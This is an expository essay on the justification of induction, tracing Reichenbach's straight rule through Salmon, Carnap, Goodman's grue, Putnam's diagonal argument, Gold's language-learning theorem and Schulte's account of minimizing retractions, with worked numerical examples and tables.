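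He knows the proportions, so he doesn't need to estimate a limit. The objection to Reichenbach concerns the step from an observed share to a limiting frequency, while Peirce's puzzle concerns the step from that frequency to a single decision. Someone who has seen 60 heads in 100 tosses and wants to bet on the next toss has to take both steps.

In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), Peirce returned to the second step. If a lady is afraid to board a steamer, he said, it is a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of probability teaches what it is wise to do in an individual case, since the theory describes only what will happen in the long run.

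Reichenbach thought that repetition solves the problem. A gambler who keeps betting against one face of a die will win five sixths of the bets. Strictly speaking, a single throw has no probability, but people who consistently act as if it had one will do best. This argument justifies a habit of betting, but Peirce's man draws only once. We could treat the draw as one of the many risks in his life, but no number of smaller successes would make up for everlasting misery.

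Salmon proposed a separate rule for inferring short-run frequencies from long-run ones. Once we know the long-run frequency, we should predict that the frequency in the next short run will be close to it, or at least close enough for practical purposes. His 1955 paper tried to justify this rule on the assumption that we already know the long-run frequency.

Even with that assumption, a limit is not enough to support the rule. Changing any finite number of outcomes in a series leaves its limit the same, so a limit implies nothing about the next hundred tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times, then tails 100 times, and keeps alternating this way. The limit is one half, but someone who predicts about 50 heads in each block of 100 will be wrong every time. Excluding such cases requires an assumption about the order of the outcomes as well as their limiting frequency. Peirce's case is harder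 still, because the share of red cards in a single draw can only be 0 or 1. The proportion in the better pack, 25/26, is close to 1, but if it were 0.60, neither possible result would be close to it.

In practice we also have to estimate the long-run frequency, so we again face the problem of choosing among convergent rules. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, someone who combines Salmon's rule with the straight rule will predict about 60 heads in the next 100 tosses, while someone who combines it with the rule that adds 300 imaginary heads will predict about 90.

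## Can further conditions on estimates pick out one rule?

Salmon wanted a reason to predict about 60 heads in the next 100 tosses rather than 90. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he rejected Reichenbach's appeal to simplicity because the convergent rules are not empirically equivalent. In papers published between 1956 and 1963, Salmon looked for conditions that estimates should meet at every stage, hoping that only the straight rule would meet them all.

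### Estimates that add up to one

Salmon began with what he called normalizing conditions, which apply when exactly one of a list of outcomes, such as heads and tails, occurs in each trial. No estimate may be negative, and the estimates for all the outcomes must sum to 1. Limiting frequencies have both properties, so if a set of estimates lacks either, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

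Write the estimate for outcome i as its observed share plus a correction:

eᵢ = mᵢ/n + cᵢ

The observed shares already sum to 1, so the corrections must sum to 0. This excludes every rule that adds the same nonzero amount to each outcome's share. Under such a rule, someone who adds 0.30 to the share of heads after 60 heads in 100 tosses must also add 0.30 to the share of tails. The two estimates are then 0.90 and 0.70, which sum to 1.60.

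Someone who adds 0.30 to the observed frequency of heads and subtracts 0.30 from that of tails avoids this problem. The estimate for tails becomes negative if fewer than 30% of tosses land tails, but the rule can keep its estimates between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule also avoids the problem. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, its estimate is about 0.002 below the observed frequency for heads and the same amount above it for tails.

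There is a good argument for the normalizing conditions, but it depends on accuracy rather than convergence. Replacing the estimates 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.60 and 0.40, for example, lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.18, whatever the true frequencies are. Anyone who cares about accuracy at toss 100 therefore has a reason to obey the conditions. Caring only about convergence gives no such reason, because a rule can break the conditions for a million tosses and still converge.

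### Carnap's family of rules

The rules that gave Salmon more trouble came from Carnap's inductive logic. If an outcome has occurred m times in n trials and there are k possible outcomes, Carnap's estimate is

(m + L/k)/(n + L)

where L is a number that the user chooses. It works like a stock of imaginary trials, divided equally among the outcomes. Setting L to 0 gives the straight rule, and setting it to 2 with two outcomes gives Laplace's rule. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed share and 1/k:

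n/(n + L) × m/n + L/(n + L) × 1/k

For any finite L, the weight on 1/k shrinks to zero as n grows, so the rule converges. If L is infinite, the estimate stays at 1/k whatever the evidence. The estimates for all k outcomes sum to 1 for every L, so the normalizing conditions exclude none of these rules.

One can derive rules of this kind from an assumption made by the logician W. E. Johnson, that the probability that the next observation is of a given type depends only on how many observations there have been and how many were of that type. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that, for endless sequences whose order does not matter, this assumption leaves only what statisticians call Dirichlet priors. These priors in effect add a fixed number of imaginary cases of each type, and Carnap's formula is the version that adds the same number for every type. In the 1960s and 1970s,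 philosophers weakened Johnson's assumption so that predictions could also depend on how many types had turned up so far, which allowed a wider class of rules.

### Changing the vocabulary

Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn, six of them red, and uses Carnap's formula with L = 2. If the possible outcomes are "red" and "not red", the estimate for red is 7/12, or 0.583. If "not red" is divided into blue and green, there are three outcomes, and the estimate for red becomes (6 + 2/3)/12, or 0.556. As "not red" is divided into more colours, the estimate falls towards 0.5. The straight rule gives 0.6 however the other colours are divided.

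Salmon's criterion of linguistic invariance forbids this dependence. A rule must give the same estimate whichever language we use to describe the same evidence. In 1961 Salmon showed that the straight rule is the only rule in Carnap's family that meets the criterion.

Salmon argued that the other rules lead to contradiction, and they do for someone who uses both vocabularies. If that person treats each estimate as a fair price for a ticket worth a dollar if the next ball is red, a trader can sell them the ticket for 58.3 cents and buy it back for 55.6, so they lose almost three cents whatever colour the ball is. But someone who uses only "red" and "not red" never contradicts themselves, so to criticize them Salmon needs the further claim that the choice of words should not affect the estimate.

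The claim is attractive, and statisticians later adopted it for their own reasons. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, distinguish two requirements in it. Renaming categories should not affect predictions, and merging categories should not affect predictions that ignore the difference between them. They credit the statistician Peter Walley with a model that meets both requirements by giving a range instead of a single number. For example, we can keep Carnap's two imaginary draws but leave their colours open. After six red balls in ten real draws, the estimate for red then runs from 6/12 to 8/12, however many other colours we distinguish.

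This range shrinks towards the limiting frequency as the draws continue, so the straight rule is not the only convergent method whose answers don't depend on vocabulary. The range may also be more sensible when evidence is scarce. After one red ball, the straight rule estimates 1 for red and 0 for every other colour, while the range for red runs from 1/3 to 1.

There is also reason to doubt that vocabulary should never matter. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* cites Salmon's papers as rare early work on the problem. It studies procedures that infer probabilities from statements about other probabilities. One such procedure, maximum entropy, spreads probability as evenly as the premises allow. If we know nothing about an object, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful. If we instead define "colourful" as "red, blue or green"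 and treat these as three separate properties, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight possible combinations include at least one of the colours.

Halpern and Koller prove that a procedure that ignores irrelevant information can avoid all dependence on the choice of language only if it concludes essentially nothing beyond what the premises entail. The theorem does not refute the straight rule, because the procedures it covers do not start from counts of observations. But Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information, and that we should ask for invariance only under suitable changes of language. For example, we might accept a change from "colourful" to "red, blue or green", but not from "red" to "sparrow".

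### Grue emeralds

Salmon also had to limit the changes of language, because of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Suppose we have observed 100 emeralds, all of them green. Call an emerald "grue" if it is one of these 100 and is green, or if it is observed later and is blue. All the emeralds observed so far are then both green and grue.

The limiting frequency of grue emeralds is the same as that of blue ones, because the first hundred emeralds don't affect a limit. The straight rule estimates this frequency as 0 if we count blue emeralds and as 1 if we count grue ones. Carnap's rule gave 0.583 and 0.556 for the same frequency, which is a much smaller conflict. So if linguistic invariance covers every predicate we can define, it excludes the straight rule too.

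Hitchcock (2017) notes in *Introductory Essay* that Salmon thought his vindication needed an answer to Goodman. *On Vindicating Induction* argues that the straight rule leads to no contradiction if we suitably restrict the predicates. Salmon allowed only predicates that we can teach by pointing to examples that look alike. "Green" passes this test but "grue" fails it, because to tell whether an emerald is grue we must know when it was observed as well as how it looks.

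This identifies a real difference between the two predicates, at least for creatures with eyes like ours. But it does not explain why someone looking for limiting frequencies should count only properties that are visible in this way. The first hundred emeralds may be green even though the limiting frequency of blue emeralds is 1, and in that world counting grue emeralds gives the right estimate from the start.

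Skyrms argued in 1965 that no solution that merely bans odd predicates can succeed. He also thought that Reichenbach's case for the aim of finding limits needs similarly odd predicates. Reichenbach's reply about the clairvoyant, for instance, relies on the predicate "correctly predicted by the clairvoyant", a property that no one can see by looking at the event. If Salmon bans this predicate, he loses an argument that limits exist wherever prediction succeeds, but if he allows it, he needs some other reason to ban "grue".

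### Should the order of the observations matter?

In *Salmon's Vindication*, Hacking (1965) read Salmon as claiming that adding linguistic invariance to Reichenbach's own reasoning is enough to justify the straight rule. He thought the claim so remarkable that its difficulties were worth recording.

Even without odd predicates, the two conditions allow strange rules. Suppose a rule counts the first toss a million times and every later toss once. Its estimates are never negative and sum to 1, they do not depend on how we divide or name the outcomes, and they converge, because the extra weight on the first toss matters less and less. But if the first toss was heads, the estimate after 60 heads in 100 tosses is more than 0.9999.

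This rule depends on the order of the tosses. Salmon considers only inferences from observed frequencies, which do not record the order, so his discussion excludes such rules. Hacking made this assumption explicit as a symmetry condition, which requires the same estimate for any two records that differ only in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hacking's result that symmetry, together with stronger versions of Salmon's two conditions, is necessary and sufficient to select the straight rule from the convergent ones.

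A simple case shows how the conditions work together. Suppose ten draws from an urn give ten different shades, and there are no others. By symmetry, the order of the draws can't affect a shade's estimate, and by invariance, neither can its name. The ten estimates are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 0.1. If six of the shades are kinds of red, the estimate for red is 0.6, and by invariance it must be the same for someone who never distinguished the shades. This is the straight rule's estimate, derived without appeal to convergence.

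Symmetry is hard for a follower of Reichenbach to defend. The straight rule estimates the frequency of heads as 0.60 both for a coin that lands tails 40 times and then heads 60 times and for one that gives the same totals in no apparent order. This would be reasonable if we knew the order carried no information, but the first record suggests that something about the coin changed. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can adopt symmetry as a description of their own opinions, but for someone who thinks probabilities are frequencies, it is an assumption about the coin.

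In 1991 Salmon conceded that Reichenbach was not entitled to that assumption. The straight rule is supposed to work for someone who has no results from earlier inductions, and only such results could support a factual claim about the coin. Salmon proposed that we wager on symmetry when we choose a sequence to study, then test for it when we assess the results, for example by comparing the first hundred tosses with the second hundred. This would be good practice, but even if the two hundreds agree, we still need an induction to conclude that order will not matter in later tosses.

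Salmon also came to base linguistic invariance on a preference for simple systems of rules, following a suggestion by the philosopher John Clendinnen. Like the other conditions, this preference is a further norm that someone who wants only to find the limit could reject.

### The fastest rules

In 1994 the philosopher Cory Juhl tried to get a condition out of the aim itself. If we want to find the limit, we should presumably want to find it sooner rather than later. Take a data stream w whose limiting relative frequency is p, and a margin of error c. Method M beats method M′ on this stream and margin if there is a time m such that

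|M(w|n) − p| ≤ c for every n ≥ m, but |M′(w|m) − p| > c

M beats M′ on a given stream and margin if M comes within the margin for good strictly before M′ does. M is faster than M′ if M beats M′ on some stream and margin and M′ never beats M. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster.

No single rule is fastest. The rule that adds 300 imaginary heads converges faster than the straight rule on some streams and more slowly on others. But Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that uncountably many convergent rules are not.

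Nielsen and Wofsey's *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence* gives an example of a rule that is not speed-optimal. It follows the straight rule's estimates for heads, except that it gives 0.5 after two tails in a row. If the first toss is tails, the rule estimates 0. Its next estimate is 0.5 whatever the second toss is, because the exception applies if it is tails, and half the tosses are heads if it is heads. Changing the first estimate from 0 to 0.5 therefore never delays convergence. If the tosses keep alternating between tails and heads, the change brings the estimates within 0.2 of the limit, 0.5, one toss earlier.

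Juhl left open whether every short-run behaviour is compatible with speed-optimality, and suggested that a negative answer would resolve the main objection to Reichenbach. Nielsen and Wofsey proved that some short-run behaviour is incompatible with it. A finite set of early estimates can belong to a speed-optimal rule if and only if it is dynamically coherent. When the set covers every record up to some length, coherence means that each estimate before the last stage lies between the two that could follow it, one after heads and one after tails. It is still unknown whether every convergent rule that is coherent throughout is speed-optimal.

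The rule that adds 0.30 until the millionth toss fails this test. If 60% of the first million tosses are heads, its estimate is 0.90 and will drop to about 0.60 on the next toss, whichever way the coin lands.

 

Other odd rules are speed-optimal too. Juhl showed that a convergent rule is speed-optimal if heads never lower its estimate for heads and tails never raise it. Every rule that adds a fixed number of imaginary heads and tails has this property. These include all of Carnap's convergent rules for two outcomes, and also the rule that adds 300 imaginary heads, which still gives 0.90 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. The rule that counts the first toss a million times has the property as well. Nielsen and Wofsey's theorem allows any estimate from 0 to 1 after those 100 tosses, because coherence restricts only how estimates at different times fit together.

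A preference for faster rules follows more plausibly from the aim of finding the limit than Salmon's conditions do. Switching to a faster rule never delays finding the limit in any world, and it finds the limit sooner in at least one. But this also makes speed a weak condition, because it can't favor one rule over another if the first is slower in even one world.

A speed-optimal rule can even be counter-inductive for a while. Suppose that someone uses the observed share of tails as the estimate for heads during the first million tosses. Each head lowers the estimate and each tail raises it, so each estimate lies between the two possible next ones, and the theorem guarantees a speed-optimal way to continue. One way is to treat the millionth estimate as if it were the share of heads in the first million tosses, and then count the later tosses as they fall. If 60% of the first million tosses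 are heads and 40% of the later ones are, this estimate is already about right at the millionth toss, while the straight rule needs about 20 million tosses to come within one percentage point.

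## Which questions can be answered in the limit, and which cannot?

Salmon, Hacking and Juhl kept to Reichenbach's question of what value a frequency approaches. Hilary Putnam, a former student of Reichenbach, applied the same standard of success to questions of any kind. E. Mark Gold, who wanted to understand how people acquire language, arrived at the same idea independently, as Schulte notes. In *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, Kelly describes the resulting field, formal learning theory, as a fusion of Reichenbach's standards with the techniques of logic and the theory of computation.

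The link with computation was there early. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary notion of a decision procedure, which runs for a while, prints "yes" or "no" and stops. In his version, the machine may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether the latest answer is the last. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. But a machine can print "no", start running the program in question, and print "yes" if the program stops. This is the bold method for ravens, with each further step of the program in place of another black raven. Putnam borrowed Reichenbach's word "posit" to describe how we use such a machine. If we always posit that its latest answer is correct, we make finitely many mistakes and end up right. The Journal of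 Symbolic Logic (1965) printed his paper directly after Gold's "Limiting recursion".

### Putnam's case against Carnap

Carnap's inductive logic assigns each hypothesis a degree of confirmation, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the evidence. Putnam argued in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted 1979) that no definition of this number can be adequate.

Suppose that objects come in a fixed order and that each is either red or not. Putnam's example of a law was that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Suppose also that no others are. Then 168 of the first 1,008 objects are red, and so is the next one, because 1,009 is prime. But after the first 1,008 objects, Carnap's formula with L = 2 gives a probability of only 169/1010, or about 0.17, that the next is red. The formula does even worse as primes become rarer. It cannot capture the law because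 it uses only the number of red objects, not their positions.

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2016) recounts Carnap's reply to Putnam. Carnap pointed out that his published methods did not assume that the objects have an order. For ordered objects, he would consider only laws that make each object depend on a fixed number of the objects just before it. These include a law that colours strictly alternate, but not a law about prime numbers, which he thought no physicist would take seriously. Putnam held that scientists could establish such a law if it were true, and that an adequate account of their methods must therefore allow for it.

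A cleverer formula could take positions into account, but Putnam had a general argument against all of them. Call a law computable if a computer can work out from it the colour of every object. Putnam required that if a computable law is true, the probability of what it predicts next should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Suppose that some computable formula meets this requirement. Someone who knows the formula can then construct a sequence to defeat it:

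1. Show red objects until the formula gives "red" a probability above one half for the next object. This must happen, because "every object is red" is a computable law.
2. Make the next object blue.
3. Show red objects again until the probability of "red" is above one half. This must happen too, because "every object is red except that one" is also a computable law.
4. Make the next object blue, and continue in this way forever.

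A computer could produce this sequence by running the formula, so the sequence follows a computable law. But the formula gives that law's prediction a probability below one half at each of the infinitely many blue objects, so it fails the requirement.

Putnam contrasted confirmation functions with a simple method that works through a list of proposed laws and always accepts the first one that the observations have not contradicted. If someone ever proposes the true law, only finitely many laws come before it on the list. Each of those that is false eventually makes a wrong prediction, so the method reaches the true law and keeps it.

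The method can find only laws on its list, and no computable list contains every computable law. Given any such list, we can define a computable law on which the first object differs from what the first law predicts, the second object from what the second law predicts, and so on. This new law is not on the list. Putnam knew this, and assumed that the proposed laws come from outside the method, as scientists think of them. Kelly and colleagues asked in 1994 why Carnap's methods should not be given the same proposals. Sterkenburg shows that Carnap's methods can use them by dividing their initial probability among the proposed laws. They then come to favour the true law if it has been proposed, just as Putnam's method does.

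Putnam's argument shows that every computable method misses some regularity that another computable method would find, not that confirmation functions are inferior to other methods. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a formula that does learn every computable law, but it is exempt from the argument only because no computer can calculate it. Learning theorists therefore ask which methods, if any, can answer a given question, rather than looking for one best method.

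### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

They define a *learning problem* as a set of rival hypotheses together with background assumptions. Exactly one hypothesis is right in each world that the assumptions allow, and the hypotheses can be written in a list, which may be endless. (Reichenbach's question does not fit this definition, because a limiting frequency can be any real number from 0 to 1, and no list contains all of those.) A question is answerable in the limit if some method is reliable for it.

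Whether a question can be answered in the limit depends on how the observations bear on each hypothesis. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if the observations, together with the background assumptions, will eventually entail it whenever it is true, and *refutable* if they will eventually contradict it whenever it is false.

| Hypothesis | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| The third raven is black | Yes | Yes |
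| Some raven is not black | Yes | No |
| All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| All but finitely many swans are white | No | No |

Refutability is stricter than falsifiability, which the philosopher Karl Popper required of scientific hypotheses. A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "The first raven is black and some other raven is not" is falsifiable, because the first raven might be white. But if all ravens are black, the hypothesis is false and no observation will ever contradict it, so it is not refutable.

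Both properties depend on the background assumptions. Consider the hypothesis that the first 100 emeralds are green and all later ones blue. If we assume that emeralds can change colour at most once, from green to blue, this hypothesis is verifiable, because the position of the first blue emerald shows whether it is true. If they could change back, no number of blue emeralds would verify it. The choice of vocabulary makes no difference, because it does not affect what the evidence entails. Linguistic invariance, which Salmon had to impose as an extra condition on estimates, therefore holds here automatically.

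### Two hypotheses about swans

The last row of the table comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An inquirer assumes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and wants to know which. Neither hypothesis is refutable, because any swans seen so far could be the exceptions.

The bold method for ravens, which keeps a hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, fails for swans. Suppose the inquirer adopts the hypothesis that all but finitely many swans are white, and every swan from then on is black. At each stage the inquirer has seen only finitely many black swans, so the evidence never contradicts the hypothesis, and the inquirer believes a falsehood forever.

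A reliable method has to give up hypotheses that could still be true. One such method starts with either "black" or "white" and switches to the other when more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. If an inquirer starts with "black" and sees 50 black swans followed by 100 white ones, 67% of the swans are white, so the answer is still "black". If white swans keep coming, the answer changes to "white" at the 117th white swan, when 117 of 167 swans are white. If every swan after that is black, the answer changes back to "black" once 274 of 391 swans are black.

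This method always ends up right. If there are only finitely many black swans, the share of white ones approaches 100%. Eventually that share stays above 70%, so the method switches to "white" if it hasn't already, and the share of black swans stays too low for it to switch back. The same reasoning applies if there are only finitely many white swans.

Any fixed percentage above 0 and below 100, not just 70%, gives a reliable method, but the methods disagree along the way. After 50 black swans and 100 white ones, an inquirer who used 60% would already have switched to "white".

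### What makes a question answerable

A reliable method for answering a question in the limit exists if and only if each of the question's hypotheses is equivalent to a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. Such a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B or C or ..." whose parts are each refutable and can be put in a list.

The swan question meets the condition. "All but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "no swans are black, or at most one is, or at most two are, ...". Each part is refutable. For example, a fourth black swan would refute "at most three swans are black". The raven question meets the condition too. "All ravens are black" is already refutable, and "some raven is not black" is equivalent to "the first raven is not black, or the second is not, ...".

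The condition is sufficient because the following method eventually settles on the right answer. The method puts the refutable parts of all the hypotheses into a single list. At each stage, it finds the first part that the evidence has not contradicted and answers with the hypothesis that part belongs to. Some part on the list is true. Only finitely many parts come before the first true one, and the evidence eventually contradicts each of them. From then on, the method stays with the true part and so gives the right answer. This is Putnam's method of working through proposed laws, applied to parts of hypotheses.

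For the swans, the list might begin "no black swans, no white swans, at most one black swan, at most one white swan". The method then amounts to answering with whichever colour has been more common so far, or "white" if there is a tie. So an inquirer can keep a claim until the evidence contradicts it, provided the claim is one of the stronger, refutable ones, such as "at most 50 swans are black".

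To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a method M is reliable, and let H be one of the hypotheses. For each time n, the claim that M will answer H at every time from n on is refutable, because if it is false, M will give a different answer at time n or later, and the evidence up to then will show this. Since M is reliable, H is true exactly when M eventually settles on it. H is therefore equivalent to "M answers H from time 1 on, or from time 2 on, ...", which is a countable disjunction of refutable claims.

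Putnam had proved a counterpart for computers in 1965. A trial-and-error machine can answer a yes-or-no question about numbers exactly when both "yes" and "no" can be written as "there is an a such that, for every b, R(a, b)", where a computer can check whether R holds for any given a and b. For any fixed a, the claim that R(a, b) holds for every b is refutable, because a computer that tries b = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a counterexample if one exists.

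The parts in the swan example overlap, because "at most two" and "at most three" are both true in a world with two black swans. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) characterizes the questions that can be answered in the limit using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies open and closed sets. Verifiable hypotheses behave exactly like open sets and refutable ones like closed sets. In this version the parts do not overlap, but each may combine a verifiable claim with a refutable one, as "exactly two swans are black" combines "at least two are" with "at most two are".

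The list method in the general theorem has to detect at once when the evidence contradicts a claim, but a computer may need more time and more data to detect the contradiction. Schulte reports a question that a computer can answer in the limit, but that even methods far more powerful than any computer cannot answer if they follow the seemingly sensible rule of rejecting each hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it.

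### Questions without a reliable method

Some questions are unanswerable because two hypotheses fit the same endless data stream, as in the hard raven problem. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this can happen in neuropsychology. Researchers compare the abilities of healthy people and people with brain damage to infer which parts of the mind depend on which, but some possible arrangements would produce the same pattern of abilities, however many patients they studied. Jeffrey Bub later showed that a reliable method exists under certain restrictive assumptions about how the parts connect.

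A question can also be unanswerable when every data stream has exactly one right answer. An example is whether there are finitely or infinitely many black swans, without the assumption that one colour of swan is the exception. To defeat a method, someone can show it white swans until it answers "finitely many", then a black one, then white ones until it gives that answer again, and so on. If at some stage the method never gives that answer, the remaining swans are all white, so "finitely many" is right and the method fails to settle on it. If it always does, there are infinitely many black swans, and the method keeps returning to the wrong answer.

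Gold used a strategy of this kind for languages. In his model, a language is a set of strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The learner sees the strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. Every string in the language appears sooner or later, but the learner is never told which strings are not in it. A learner identifies a class of languages if, for every language in the class and every order of presentation, its guesses eventually settle on the right language.

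Gold's theorem of 1967, as stated by Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, is that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose that the infinite language consists of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, and that some learner identifies every finite language. Then:

1. Show the learner the string a again and again. This is a legitimate presentation of the language whose only string is a, so the learner must eventually guess that language.
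2. When it does, show it aa again and again. The whole presentation now fits the language that contains just a and aa, so the learner must eventually guess that one.
3. When it does, move on to aaa, and continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence contains every string of the infinite language and nothing else, so it is a valid presentation of that language. But the learner guesses one finite language after another and never settles on the infinite one. The same construction works for any other infinite language, with its strings in place of a, aa and aaa. The proof does not depend on the learner's computing power.

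Each half of the task is easy on its own. If the language is known to be finite, the learner can guess that it contains only the strings seen so far, and will be right once they have all appeared. If the language is known to be the infinite one, there is nothing to learn. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the combined task becomes possible if the learner also finds out which strings are not in the language. It can then guess the infinite language until it learns that one of that language's strings is missing, and after that guess that the language contains only the strings it knows are in it.

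In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the general condition for learning from examples alone. Each language in the class must have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of its strings. No other language in the class may contain the tell-tale and also lie entirely inside the first language. After seeing the tell-tale, the learner can guess the language without the risk of guessing one that is too large. In Gold's class the infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that even the class of regular languages, which a machine with fixed finite memory can recognize, fails the condition. It adds that a learning algorithm needs some way to find the tell-tales.

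Many cognitive scientists have connected Gold's theorem with an argument for innate knowledge of language. According to this argument, if children never learn which strings are not sentences, something innate must keep them from adopting too permissive a grammar. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. It implies that a successful learner must face a narrower class of languages, have better evidence or meet a weaker standard, but not that any narrowing comes from knowledge specific to language. The theorem also requires the learner to succeed for every order of presentation, including one chosen by an opponent who knows how the learner guesses, whereas parents do not choose their sentences to make a child fail.

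More recent work changes the task. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Charikar and colleagues count a learner as successful if its short list of candidates includes the right language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's framework, in which a learner only has to generate new strings of the language, not identify it.

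### What the standard rules out

Even for answerable questions, requiring convergence in the limit rules out many methods, including the sceptical method for ravens and clinging to one hypothesis about swans. It also rules out concluding, after each green emerald, that all the emeralds still to come are blue. If every emerald is green, someone using this method never concludes that they all are.

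As with estimates, though, the standard does not restrict a method's answers over any finite initial stretch of observations. The list method's guarantee, for example, holds for any order of the list. Suppose the list for the raven problem starts with "raven number 1,000,001 is not black", followed by "all ravens are black" and then by "the first raven is not black", "the second raven is not black" and so on. If the first million ravens are all black, someone using this list will still answer after each one that not all ravens are black. If the next raven is black too, the answer changes to "all ravens are black", and if a white one turns up later, it changes back. The bold method would have changed its answer only once on the same observations.

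## How does a limit on changes of mind constrain what a method may say now?

Someone who still denies that all ravens are black after seeing a million black ravens may have to change their answer twice, while the bold method changes its answer at most once. Convergence in the limit ignores this difference. The main reply to the short-run problem is that inquirers have reason to care about the difference, because they want to reach the truth eventually and give up as few answers as possible on the way.

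Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's argument needed further norms of rationality before it could guide anyone in the short run. Schulte replies that further aims are enough. One such aim is stability, which has a long history. Plato's *Meno* treats true opinions as worth little if they do not stay, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed to the effort of retraining a scientific community that changes its theories.

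### Counting retractions

A method *retracts* when it replaces an answer with a different one or with "no answer yet". Moving from "no answer yet" to an answer is not a retraction. If the third raven is the first white one, the bold method retracts once, at that raven.

Only reliable methods should be compared by their retractions. Otherwise the sceptical method would be ideal, since it never gives an answer that later evidence could overturn, and a method that always answers "yes", whatever the evidence, would do just as well. Even among reliable methods, the way of comparing them matters.

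One way to compare methods is world by world, preferring a method if it never retracts more often than its rival and sometimes retracts less often. Suppose the rival to the bold method waits for the second raven before answering. If the first raven is black and the second is white, only the bold method retracts. In every other world they retract equally often, so waiting is better. But waiting for the third raven is better still, and so on without end. Accepting every step of this argument leads to the sceptical method, which is not reliable.

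Schulte proved that this happens whenever a question requires induction. If a reliable method retracts in some world, we can replace its first answer there with "no answer yet" until the point where it would have retracted that answer. The new method retracts one fewer time in that world and no more often in any other. So if no reliable method does better than a given one, that method never retracts. But a reliable method that never retracts can give an answer only when the evidence entails it, since otherwise the answer would be false in some possible world and the method would have to retract it there.

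The same reasoning can keep people from giving up a belief. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conjectured that some program matches human intelligence. Schulte imagines researchers who believe this while one program after another fails. They could always try one more before giving up, because a success would save them a retraction and a failure would not add one. So they never give up, and if no such program were possible, they would never find out.

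### The worst case

The alternative is to compare methods by the largest number of retractions that each might need. Write r(M, w) for the number of times that method M retracts in world w. A reliable method *minimaxes retractions* if no other reliable method has a smaller value of

max r(M, w) over all w ∈ K

In the raven example, the worst-case number of retractions is at least one for every reliable method. A reliable method that sees only black ravens must at some point answer "all ravens are black", and it must retract that answer if the next raven is white. The bold method never retracts more than once, so it minimizes the worst-case number of retractions.

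Now suppose that a reliable method answers "some raven is not black" after ten black ravens. An opponent who chooses the ravens can make it retract twice:

1. Show more black ravens. The method must eventually answer "all ravens are black", or it would never reach the truth in the all-black world. By then it has retracted at least once.
2. Show a white raven. The method must eventually return to "some raven is not black", which requires another retraction.

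The argument holds after one black raven or a million. Convergence alone permits either answer at any stage, but the limit on retractions forbids the answer "some raven is not black" as long as every observed raven is black.

This verdict depends on looking at the worst case. The table compares the bold method with the method that denies that all ravens are black until it has seen more than a million black ones.

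| First white raven | Bold method | Method that denies it for a million ravens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right from raven 1, no retractions | Right from raven 1,000,001, one retraction |
| Number 1 | Right from raven 1, no retractions | Right from raven 1, no retractions |
| Number 2 to 1,000,001 | Right from the first white raven, one retraction | Right from raven 1, no retractions |
| Later | Right from the first white raven, one retraction | Right from the first white raven, two retractions |

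Neither method is better in every world. The bold method does worse if a white raven turns up reasonably early. An inquirer who thought this very likely would have a reason to prefer the other method.

Critics often complain that minimax reasoning sacrifices good outcomes to guard against bad ones. Schulte answers that a method like the bold one also does well in the best case, where it reaches the truth without retractions. But in the table, the other method needs no retractions in its best case either. A better defence is that the inquirer may have no idea when a white raven is likely to appear. Schulte wanted comparisons that do not depend on personal probabilities, and the worst case provides one.

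### Goodman's riddle as a learning problem

Salmon had to ban "grue" to protect the straight rule. In Schulte's treatment of Goodman's riddle, the inquirer takes grue hypotheses as seriously as "all emeralds are green". There is one grue hypothesis for each switching time t. If all emeralds are grue(t), those before number t are green and those from number t on are blue. The background assumption is that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(t) for some t.

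The natural rule outputs "all emeralds are green" until a blue one appears. If the first blue emerald is number t, the rule outputs "all emeralds are grue(t)" from then on, and that answer must be right. The rule therefore retracts an answer at most once.

Suppose that another reliable rule answers "all emeralds are grue(5)" after two green emeralds. If an opponent keeps showing green ones, the fifth refutes this answer, and the rule must eventually conclude that all emeralds are green. If it does so at the twelfth emerald, the opponent can make the thirteenth blue and force a second retraction. The same strategy forces two retractions from any reliable rule that answers with a grue hypothesis after seeing only green emeralds.

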